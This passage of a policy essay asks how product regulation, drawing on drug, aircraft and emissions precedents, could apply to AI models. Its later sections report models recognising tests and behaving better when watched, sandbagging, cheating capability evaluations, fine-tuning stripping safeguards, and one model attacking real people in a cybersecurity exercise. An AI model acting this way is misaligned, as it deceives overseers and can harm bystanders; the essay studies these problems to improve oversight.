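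Small changes in manufacturing can matter. In 1998 the makers of Eprex, an anaemia drug sold outside the United States, replaced one stabilising ingredient with another. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells, and researchers have never fully agreed on why.

Regulators can also treat two versions of a product as different when the difference turns out to be unimportant. In 2008 the FDA decided that Genzyme's enzyme drug Myozyme was a different product when made in a larger tank, because the sugar chains differed. The larger-tank version reached the market in 2010 under a separate approval and a new name, Lumizyme. In 2014 the agency reviewed newer data and concluded that the two were comparable. Under American law, other companies' copies of such drugs need only be "highly similar" to the original, with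 no clinically meaningful differences.

Medicines that pharmacists mix to order hardly meet this condition. A pharmacist might make a liquid version of a tablet for one child who can't swallow it. Nobody could run a trial of each mixture, so American law exempts them from approval and relies on the pharmacist's licence and the doctor's prescription. In 2012 a Massachusetts company that was supposed to mix medicines to order shipped thousands of contaminated steroid injections to clinics around the country, and more than 60 people died. Congress then created a category for pharmacies that mix in bulk, which are federally inspected but still don't need approval for each product.

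The exemption mostly excludes mixtures that are essentially copies of a drug already on sale. When a shortage of the weight-loss drug semaglutide ended in 2025, some sellers added vitamin B12 to their versions and argued that these were not copies. Generic manufacturers, by contrast, want the FDA to find their products the same as the original. Some firms will redesign their products to fall on whichever side of a regulator's boundary costs less to comply with.

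Aircraft raise the problem of change over time because manufacturers keep altering designs that stay in production for decades. The FAA calls a change minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and major otherwise. The manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the agency would have to re-examine substantially the whole aircraft.

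Many changes fall short of that, and the FAA adopted its changed-product rule for these in 2000. In principle, the altered aircraft must meet current safety rules, not those in force when the FAA certified the original. But the manufacturer can follow older rules if the change is not significant, if the change doesn't affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

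These rules can allow one certificate to cover large design changes. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later it approved the 737 MAX, with much larger engines and new flight-control software, as an amendment to the same certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. Requiring a new certificate might not have prevented them, because the software was new and already within the scope of the review. The case shows that a regulator can classify a change correctly and still misjudge it.

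Companies other than the manufacturer can alter aircraft too, for instance by converting an airliner to carry freight. They need a supplemental type certificate, which makes them responsible for the alteration and its effects on the aircraft. The original manufacturer stays responsible for the rest.

### Candidates for the regulated unit in AI

For AI, the narrowest definition of the product is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file, and a regulator could record exactly which file it had examined. But the weights alone don't determine behaviour. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The company attributed the posts to outdated instructions that were back in use for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause.

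A regulator could therefore approve the model together with its instructions and tools. This is closer to what people use, but it changes much more often. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists many changes that can alter a system's risk. Without changing the model's weights, a company can connect it to new tools or data, revise its standing instructions, replace the filters on its inputs and outputs, or reduce human oversight.

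Fine-tuning a copy of a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, gives it new weights. The amount of extra training is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues report breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

The unit could also be the service that customers use, whatever is running behind it. A name is almost no help in identifying which version a customer is using. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. The company reversed the update within days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. CERRE describes the common practice of sending randomly chosen users to a new version to compare it with the old one, so two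 customers of the same service may be using different models at the same time.

Approving each service separately can still miss problems that arise when one service uses another's output. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets its sensitivity based on the first system's rating. The first system's vendor then releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

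Finally, a government could license the firm. It would then not have to decide when one model becomes another, and its rules could reach models that a firm uses only internally. Carpenter and Ezell raise the related possibility of requiring approval for an activity, such as a large training run or the operation of a big data centre. But licensing a firm means judging its people and procedures. Unless the regulator also examines particular models, this is closer to management-based regulation than to approval regulation. Licensing developers also leaves out the companies that build services on other firms' models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies make decisions that affect risk, but often lack the original developer's expertise and private information about the model.

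Aviation suggests a regulator needn't choose only one unit to examine. Engines have their own type certificates, but an aircraft manufacturer that installs a certified engine must still show that the aircraft is safe with it installed. A regulator could likewise examine a model once, and then each important service built on it, without repeating all the work. This would work reasonably well when a service was given new tools or instructions, as long as the underlying model stayed the same.

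### The European rule on modified models

The European Union has had to decide when a modified model is a new one. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the firm that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers don't need permission before release, but they must document the model, for example, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act does not clearly define an AI model, so it is unclear who becomes a provider by modifying one.

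The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original provider does to a model, from the large initial training run onward, as part of the same model, even if the provider keeps training it for a year after launch. This is workable because the provider's duties continue for the model's whole life. If regulation relied on approving each model instead, the same definition would let one approval cover any changes the developer made later.

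Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes its generality, its capabilities or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so another company that retrained the whole model would cross the threshold at 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, about a hundred books' worth, would use 1/500,000 of that computation.

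Modifiers often can't find out how much computation the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of a fixed figure instead. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, that figure is 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in that class. For other general-purpose models it is 10²³. For very large models, this substitute threshold is much lower than the usual one. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier who knows this can use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ before becoming a provider, while one who can't find out or estimate the figure becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 50 times lower.

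A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification, including any new training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce risk. This division of responsibility resembles the one for a supplemental type certificate, but the FAA judges an alteration by its effect on the aircraft rather than by how much work went into it.

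The computation test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork. But it is a weak test of whether a model has become more dangerous, since Qi and colleagues' ten examples would fall far below the threshold. When the Commission issued the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Because the threshold is only indicative, officials could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that they become providers specifically when they exceed one third. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

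An alternative is to compare behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes measuring how a modification changes a model's profile of capabilities or its answers to individual questions. It also discusses proxies such as computation and the amount of data. Behaviour is the right thing to measure, and measuring it directly would be something like a bioequivalence test for AI. But no known measurement can show that two models are equivalent in the way that blood concentration can for two drugs. Two models could give the same answers to 10,000 test questions and still respond differently to a request for help with a weapon.

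Governments could also make the original developer police modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options that include requiring the developer to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of computation, watch for prohibited changes, and cut off customers who make them. A developer can do this when customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, but not with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and alter.

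The one-third test remains the Commission's published criterion, and officials can now enforce the duties attached to it. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The systemic-risk threshold may be due for revision. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). If the Commission raises the threshold, the substitute figure for modifiers who don't know how much computation the original model used will rise too.

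A different test applies to AI systems for specific high-risk purposes, such as hiring. These must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that providers often carry out themselves. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these rules until late 2027 or 2028.

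CERRE applies the test to a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's settings, or if the vendor switches to a newer language model. It depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so a provider can reduce the need for reassessment by describing the system broadly at the start. Regulators of medical AI use a more disciplined version of this idea by approving a plan for changes in advance. The test is harder to apply to general-purpose systems because they usually have no assessed purpose to compare a change with.

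### Whether AI is a product at all

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* grants that today's AI systems are products but argues that product rules are the wrong way to govern them. The same abilities that make a model a good tutor can help a criminal, and Leicht thinks product regulation has no way to trade off the benefits against the harms. As AI agents act more independently, it also becomes harder to hold a user or developer responsible for what they do. Some harms come from the spread of a technology through society. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone would have revealed it. Leicht would rather regulate the companies that build AI and the resources that go into it.

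The argument about trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because drug regulators make them all the time. Morphine relieves pain and can kill, and nobody can separate the two effects. The argument about harms that build up is better, but it applies to drugs as well. Each prescription for an antibiotic may be sensible while all of them together breed resistant bacteria, and the FDA's approval of a new antibiotic doesn't solve that problem. Leicht has identified harms that approving products won't prevent, which is a reason to have other policies too, but it doesn't show that a regulator couldn't tell which product it was approving.

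In *Governing Hyperobjects*, Potts (2025) argues that AI is a hyperobject, the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for something so spread out in time and space that nobody can perceive the whole of it, such as global warming. He says governments can't regulate AI because that would require observing it from outside with a good model of how it works. But he concedes that any particular AI codebase or system in use is easy to isolate and regulate. That concession matters more to a product regulator than the rest of the argument, because the regulator can work on one product at a time, just as the FDA regulates individual drugs rather than medicine as a whole.

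AI models are in one respect easier to identify than drugs. The FDA took six years to settle whether the drugs Myozyme and Lumizyme were comparable. A standard program can reduce a model file of any size to a short string of characters, called a hash, which for practical purposes is unique to that file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash. A regulator with access to a company's servers could therefore check in minutes whether the company was running the exact file the regulator had approved.

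A regulator needs to know how much a change affects a model's behaviour, and a hash can't show that. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the hash completely but usually changes the behaviour only a little. New instructions can change the behaviour a great deal without affecting the hash. Drug regulators can accept a copy of a biological drug that is only "highly similar" because they have decades of experience with which differences harm patients. That knowledge is still limited for AI models, so a regulator could say precisely which file it had tested but often not whether the results still held after a change.

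## Tests that predict how a product will behave in use

The second condition for effective central regulation is that test results predict how a product will behave in later use. Even if the product never changes after testing, the regulator has seen only a small part of what it will do. A company may test a drug on 3,000 patients before approval, and ten million people may take it afterwards.

Whether a test predicts how a product will behave in use depends largely on test relevance, which is how closely the test resembles real use in the respects that matter. To certify a jet engine, for instance, the manufacturer fires dead birds into it while it runs. In January 2009 an airliner leaving New York flew into a flock of Canada geese, lost almost all thrust in both engines and came down in the Hudson River. The engine type had passed its bird tests, but the heaviest bird in those tests weighed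 four pounds and the geese weighed about eight.

The hard part of applying the definition is knowing which respects matter. Anyone can guess that a bird's weight matters to an engine and its colour doesn't, but a new molecule's effect on the liver can't be guessed in the same way. Regulators learned most of what they know about how drugs affect the liver from drugs that hurt people.

### Knowing where to look

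Class knowledge is what a regulator has learned from earlier products of the same kind and uses to check a new one. Carpenter and Ezell observe that although a drug could in theory go wrong in infinitely many ways, in practice the list is manageable and regulators know where to look for most of the risk. The liver is near the top of the list because it breaks down so many drugs.

Hyman Zimmerman, an American liver specialist, noticed that when a drug injured patients' liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, at least one in ten of those patients died. Blood tests can detect both the injury and the jaundice. Injured liver cells leak enzymes, and bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, builds up when the liver can no longer clear it. Raised enzymes alone mean little, since aspirin and statins can raise them without doing lasting damage. Under the rule now called Hy's law, a patient's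 results are worrying if enzymes are above three times the upper limit of normal, bilirubin is above twice its limit, and there is no other explanation, such as a blocked bile duct or viral hepatitis.

The FDA put this rule into its guidance for companies in 2009. One such patient in a drug's trials is a cause for concern, and two make it very likely that the drug will cause severe liver injury in wider use.

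Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, was one of the failures behind the guidance. None of the 2,510 patients in its trials suffered liver failure, though two developed jaundice with very high liver enzymes. The FDA approved it in 1997. Patients began to die of liver failure, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2000. By 2004, when the FDA reviewed the blood thinner ximelagatran, its reviewers were looking for the pattern. About 0.5% of the patients who took ximelagatran in long-term trials had raised liver enzymes together with raised bilirubin, compared with 0.1% of patients on other treatments. The FDA refused to approve it. Some other countries had allowed it, and its manufacturer withdrew it there in 2006 after a patient suffered severe liver injury.

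Regulators learned in much the same way that some drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm. Millions of people took the antihistamine terfenadine for hay fever, nearly all of them without harm. But some antibiotics and antifungal drugs stop the body from breaking terfenadine down. In people who took both, terfenadine could build up and cause torsades de pointes, a rhythm disturbance that can kill within minutes. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998, and the heartburn drug cisapride followed in 2000 after similar deaths.

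Torsades is far too rare for an ordinary trial to detect, but almost every drug that causes it also lengthens the QT interval. This is the part of each heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers contract and then reset electrically. It shows on an electrocardiogram and normally lasts about 400 milliseconds.

In 2005 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline, known as E14, that made measuring the QT interval a standard test. In a "thorough QT study", healthy volunteers take the new drug at ordinary and high doses, a placebo, and a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the researchers can't detect the known drug's effect, they can't trust a finding that the new drug has none. The new drug passes if the upper confidence limit on its average effect stays below 10 milliseconds. Regulators can still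 approve a drug that fails, but the company must collect more heart data in later trials, and the label may carry a warning.

A revision in 2015 let companies skip the separate study if they measured the interval carefully in their earliest trials. Researchers plot each volunteer's change in QT against the drug's concentration in the blood at that moment and fit a line. If the line rises by 2 milliseconds for every 100 nanograms per millilitre, and the concentration in patients' blood will never exceed 300, the largest predicted effect is 6 milliseconds. The drug passes if the upper confidence limit on that prediction is below 10 milliseconds. Guidance in 2022 gave laboratory tests on heart-cell channels a larger role.

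The QT interval is an imperfect warning sign. The heart drug verapamil blocks the same potassium channel as terfenadine but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks calcium channels. Companies have probably abandoned some harmless compounds after a bad QT result. But there is no well-known case since 2005 of a newly approved drug leaving the market because of torsades.

### What a few thousand patients can show

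Both tests work by measuring something fairly common that comes before something rare, and a little arithmetic shows why regulators need such signs. As in the earlier example of liver failure, the chance that n patients all escape a harm of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no case appears among n patients, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true risk is below 3/n. For 3,000 patients, that limit is 1 in 1,000.

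A risk of 1 in 1,000 would be terrible in a drug for hay fever. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, a company that tested the drug on 3,000 patients would probably miss it, because the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. If a million people then took the drug, about 100 of them would be harmed. The company would have needed about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case might look like bad luck.

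Hy's law improves these odds. If about ten patients show the warning pattern for each one whose liver fails, a drug that causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000 will produce the pattern in about 1 in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 patients then has a 95% chance of including at least one who shows the pattern and an 80% chance of including two or more. The company would probably detect the danger, even though the trial would probably include no liver failures.

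The rule of three applies to harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks also happen without it, so researchers need a control group, often a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 patients in each group. A one-year trial of any size will miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

Surveillance after approval is therefore part of the test. A regulator that approves a drug on evidence from 3,000 patients relies on the next million to reveal the rarer harms, and it often learns less than it asked for. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments (31%), according to a study by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell quote. Another eight were with the agency for review, and the remaining 51 (60%) were neither fulfilled nor under review. Some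 of those may have had later deadlines, but the drugs were on sale the whole time. Surveillance looks worse for medical AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI-based tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

### Whether prediction needs a causal theory

Some researchers think that no amount of testing could do for AI what trials do for drugs. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, make the case in three steps:

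1. Results from a sample of tests say something about future cases only if a causal theory connects the two.
2. Regulators of cars and drugs have such theories. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. Many drugs work in proportion to body weight, so a dose per kilogram that is safe for some patients should be safe for others of similar weight.
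3. Deep learning, the technique behind all the recent advances in AI, has no such theory. A model adjusts billions of numbers until its outputs fit its training data, and nobody can say which features of an input it relies on.

They conclude that no benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), however large, can show before release that a model is safe. They give the example of a talking toy for children. The regulator tests it with a handful of requests, some of them dangerous, and by chance every dangerous one contains the word "help". A model that refuses any request containing that word gets full marks, but it will answer a dangerous request that doesn't contain it. Real models have made similar mistakes. One tended to answer yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and another labelled every sports photograph as tennis.

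Regulators don't always need to know how a product works to predict how it will behave in use. Doctors have used general anaesthetics, and lithium for bipolar disorder, for more than half a century without an agreed account of how either works. The FDA requires companies to test a drug in trials, but not to explain its mechanism.

Trials can test a drug without anyone knowing how it works because of randomness, which comes in two forms. Random assignment decides by lot which patients get the drug, so any difference between the groups must be due to the drug or to chance. Random sampling chooses the test cases by lot from the whole population in which people will use the product, so the result applies to the rest of that population. The rule of three assumes only that the people tested and the people treated later come from the same population. If a regulator drew 10,000 requests at random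 from everything that users will ask a chatbot, and the chatbot handled all of them safely, the regulator could be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than 3 requests in 10,000, without knowing how it works.

Drug companies don't test on representative samples. They recruit volunteers and usually leave out pregnant women, the very old and people with several illnesses, though doctors later prescribe the drug to people in all these groups. To predict how the drug will affect them, regulators rely on background knowledge about how far human bodies resemble one another, which is a loose causal theory. So a regulator needs either a representative sample or a theory good enough to make up for an unrepresentative one, and in practice drug regulators have some of each.

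The claim about cars also needs correcting. In the 1990s American rules required cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, and manufacturers responded with airbags that inflated very forcefully. Between 1990 and 2008 those airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children and small adults who would otherwise have lived. Cars that passed the test at 30 mph could still be dangerous at lower speeds because Newton's law alone does not account for the airbag. Stanovsky and colleagues call their crash example simplified and accept that regulated products still cause harm. They argue that engineers can then correct the theory, as American regulators did when they added tests with smaller dummies, but that deep learning has no theory to correct.

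The third step is mostly right. Nobody can inspect a large model's weights and work out how it will respond to an unfamiliar request. But if representative sampling works without a theory, what matters for AI is whether anyone can get a representative sample. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, which fits the models to the test. This is a serious problem for any fixed benchmark. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a model that all fail 5% of the time, tries each on the same 1,000 questions and releases the best scorer. That version will show a failure rate of a little over 3% by luck alone. Testing it on a fresh sample that the developer hasn't used to choose between versions solves this problem.

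### Sampling from real conversations

The closest thing to such a sample so far comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the faults. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts for 20 kinds of fault, such as deceiving the user about a tool, before checking how often each occurred after release. They also tested the method on earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

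OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across all these releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7.

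Other forecasts were less accurate. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of fault, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that each fault would be as common as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially where the model used tools, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

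Even so, people can forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use without a theory of why it misbehaves. This is evidence against the claim that no test, however large, is informative. But the method has the same limits as any other sampling, and those limits are severe for a safety regulator.

One limit of the method is that it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million messages has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service that handled a billion messages a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

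Sampling also does little to predict failures that people cause deliberately. A criminal who wants a model to write malware will search for a request that works, and last month's ordinary conversations may contain nothing like it. Drugs occasionally have this problem too. OxyContin tablets released an opioid over 12 hours in patients who swallowed them whole, as trial patients did, but people who crushed them first got the whole dose at once. Unlike most drugs, every widely used AI model has many people trying to make it fail.

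The predictions also depend on whose conversations go into the sample. The OpenAI researchers left out business customers, users who don't let the company train on their data, and conversations with attached files. A new kind of product has no earlier conversations to replay. Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI notes, so they must use public collections that predict less well. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers mostly test their systems with a typical adult in mind. In 2021 a ten-year-old asked a voice assistant for a challenge, and it told the child to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult tester might not have taken that answer seriously, and it would not have shown up in an average over all users.

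Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators stop relying on benchmarks and instead sort uses of AI into two groups. Where a malfunction could be grave, a human would have to oversee every decision, however well the model did on tests. Other uses would need only a warning label. The proposal gives up on testing too early for common faults, which sampling can measure. It makes more sense for rare and serious faults, although, as they concede, a human overseer who approves everything adds no protection.

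### Products that behave differently when tested

Tests on a representative sample can still mislead if the product behaves differently during the test than in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. American regulators measured emissions by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's cars tracked the speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on when these matched the test. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

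The laboratory tests did not uncover this, since the cars passed them. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting portable instruments to a few cars and driving them around California. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union began requiring emissions tests on real roads in 2017.

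Being in a trial can affect the patients, though not the molecule being tested. Patients who know they are getting the real drug tend to report feeling better, so researchers hide from both patients and doctors who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo.

AI models can respond to being tested without being programmed to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed the possibility that training encourages models to behave well in tests and differently in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it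 was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A regulator needs evaluation invariance, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines as behaving consistently whether or not the model believes it is in a test. A model that suspects a test may still meet this standard. Anthropic's own investigators looked for signs inside its models that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is needed to correct the test results.

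One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, and in some runs included a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. The newer model's pattern is uncomfortably close to Volkswagen's, but this was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

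OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose had a large one, and a false purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from the true one. The models may have been guessing what the testers wanted, often wrongly. This could also help reconcile the two experiments, because the line peralice added revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

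A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. This is sound advice because a regulator can't assume a model will always be right about which situation it is in.

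For cars, the remedy was to test on the road, and replaying real conversations comes close to that. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether exchanges came from a test or from real use. The model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. This is encouraging for detecting everyday faults, but replay helps less with the most dangerous requests. These are so rare in real traffic that testers have to make them up, and a made-up request for a biological weapon is likely to look like a test.

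### What AI evaluations can establish

Developers and governments now run several kinds of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers search for bad behaviour. How much they can learn from any of these methods depends on the question they are trying to answer.

When a model is tested for a dangerous capability, success is strong evidence that it has the capability, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A model that fails to break into a well-defended test network might have succeeded with better instructions or more time, or it might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Successes also need checking, because the model may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*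 reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to test in ways that minimise deception by the model, including sandbagging, and to build safety margins into their decisions about acceptable risk (Apollo Research, 2026). A margin is a reasonable response to a measurement error of known size, but nobody knows how large the error from deception is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

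Tests predict how often an AI model will misbehave fairly well for common faults in ordinary use, but poorly for rare ones. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, can find rare faults but doesn't measure their frequency. Ten successful attacks prove that the safeguards can fail, but testers can't tell from them how many other attacks would work or how many people will try them. No feasible amount of testing would be enough to estimate the frequency of very rare catastrophes, whether in AI models or in airliners.

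AI evaluators also lack an equivalent of Hy's law. A drug reviewer who sees two patients with the warning pattern can roughly estimate how many users will have liver failure, because earlier drugs established the ratio. AI evaluators have no comparable ratio for estimating the harm from a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in 7% of test runs.

Developers have begun to collect material for such tests. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI suspended its use inside the company and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Drug regulators learned to test for harm to the liver and heart in the same way, by finding warning signs in past failures and developing standard tests from them. But they had decades to do this, and the human liver stayed the same from one drug to the next.

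### Harms that nobody has listed

All these tests look for something that somebody has already thought of. The economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with AI the list is also incomplete. They compare red-teaming to financial regulators' stress tests, in which an institution calculates whether it would survive an imagined crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crash, but none of the imagined crises included a severe enough fall in house prices.

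Drug regulators have also missed harms they weren't looking for. In 1997 doctors in Minnesota and North Dakota noticed damaged heart valves in women who were taking fenfluramine to lose weight. The drug had been on sale for more than 20 years, and nobody had been looking for valve damage. The manufacturer withdrew it within months, and researchers later traced the damage to one of the body's serotonin receptors. Because another weight-loss drug, lorcaserin, acted on a closely related receptor, its maker had to examine thousands of patients' hearts with ultrasound. The valves looked healthy, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012 but ordered a further trial to look for heart problems. That trial, of about 12,000 patients, found cancer in 7.7% of those taking lorcaserin and 7.1% of those on a placebo, and in 2020 the maker withdrew the drug at the FDA's request.

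The list of ways a drug can do harm grows slowly, because the body has a limited number of organs and doctors know the main ways each one fails. A general-purpose AI model can do harm through almost anything a person can do with words or a computer, and each more capable model adds to the list.

Tests can, to some extent, search for harms that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues used an automated auditor to search the simulated conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had named yet. Applied to GPT-5.1 before release, it would have caught the model's habit of using the browser as a calculator, the only new kind of misbehaviour they identified in the releases they studied. The auditor could find this habit because it showed up within a single reply. Williams and Scurrell are more concerned about harms that build up over months of conversation, such as a teenager's growing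 dependence on an AI companion, where each reply may look harmless.

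## Stable designs and long service records

Many faults appear only after people start using a product. The more closely the next product resembles the last, the more that experience helps a regulator judge it. The third condition is therefore design stability, which means changing a design only in small steps so that service experience with earlier versions still applies. Regulators count that experience in hours, flights, patients or reactor-years.

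Drug regulation hardly depends on this condition, because a molecule stays the same while it is on sale and a new molecule goes through its own trials. Stability matters most for machines whose worst failures are too rare for any test to measure. Airliners are the best-studied case, largely because of work by the sociologist John Downer.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA expects any system whose failure could bring down an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight-hours. Downer starts from the fact that no test can show this. A single test article would have to run for more than 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, and a thousand running at once would need 114 years. Showing the required rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years on one test bench.

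Engineers get around the problem with redundancy, which means fitting spare parts that can take over when others fail. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers and can fly on any one of them. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

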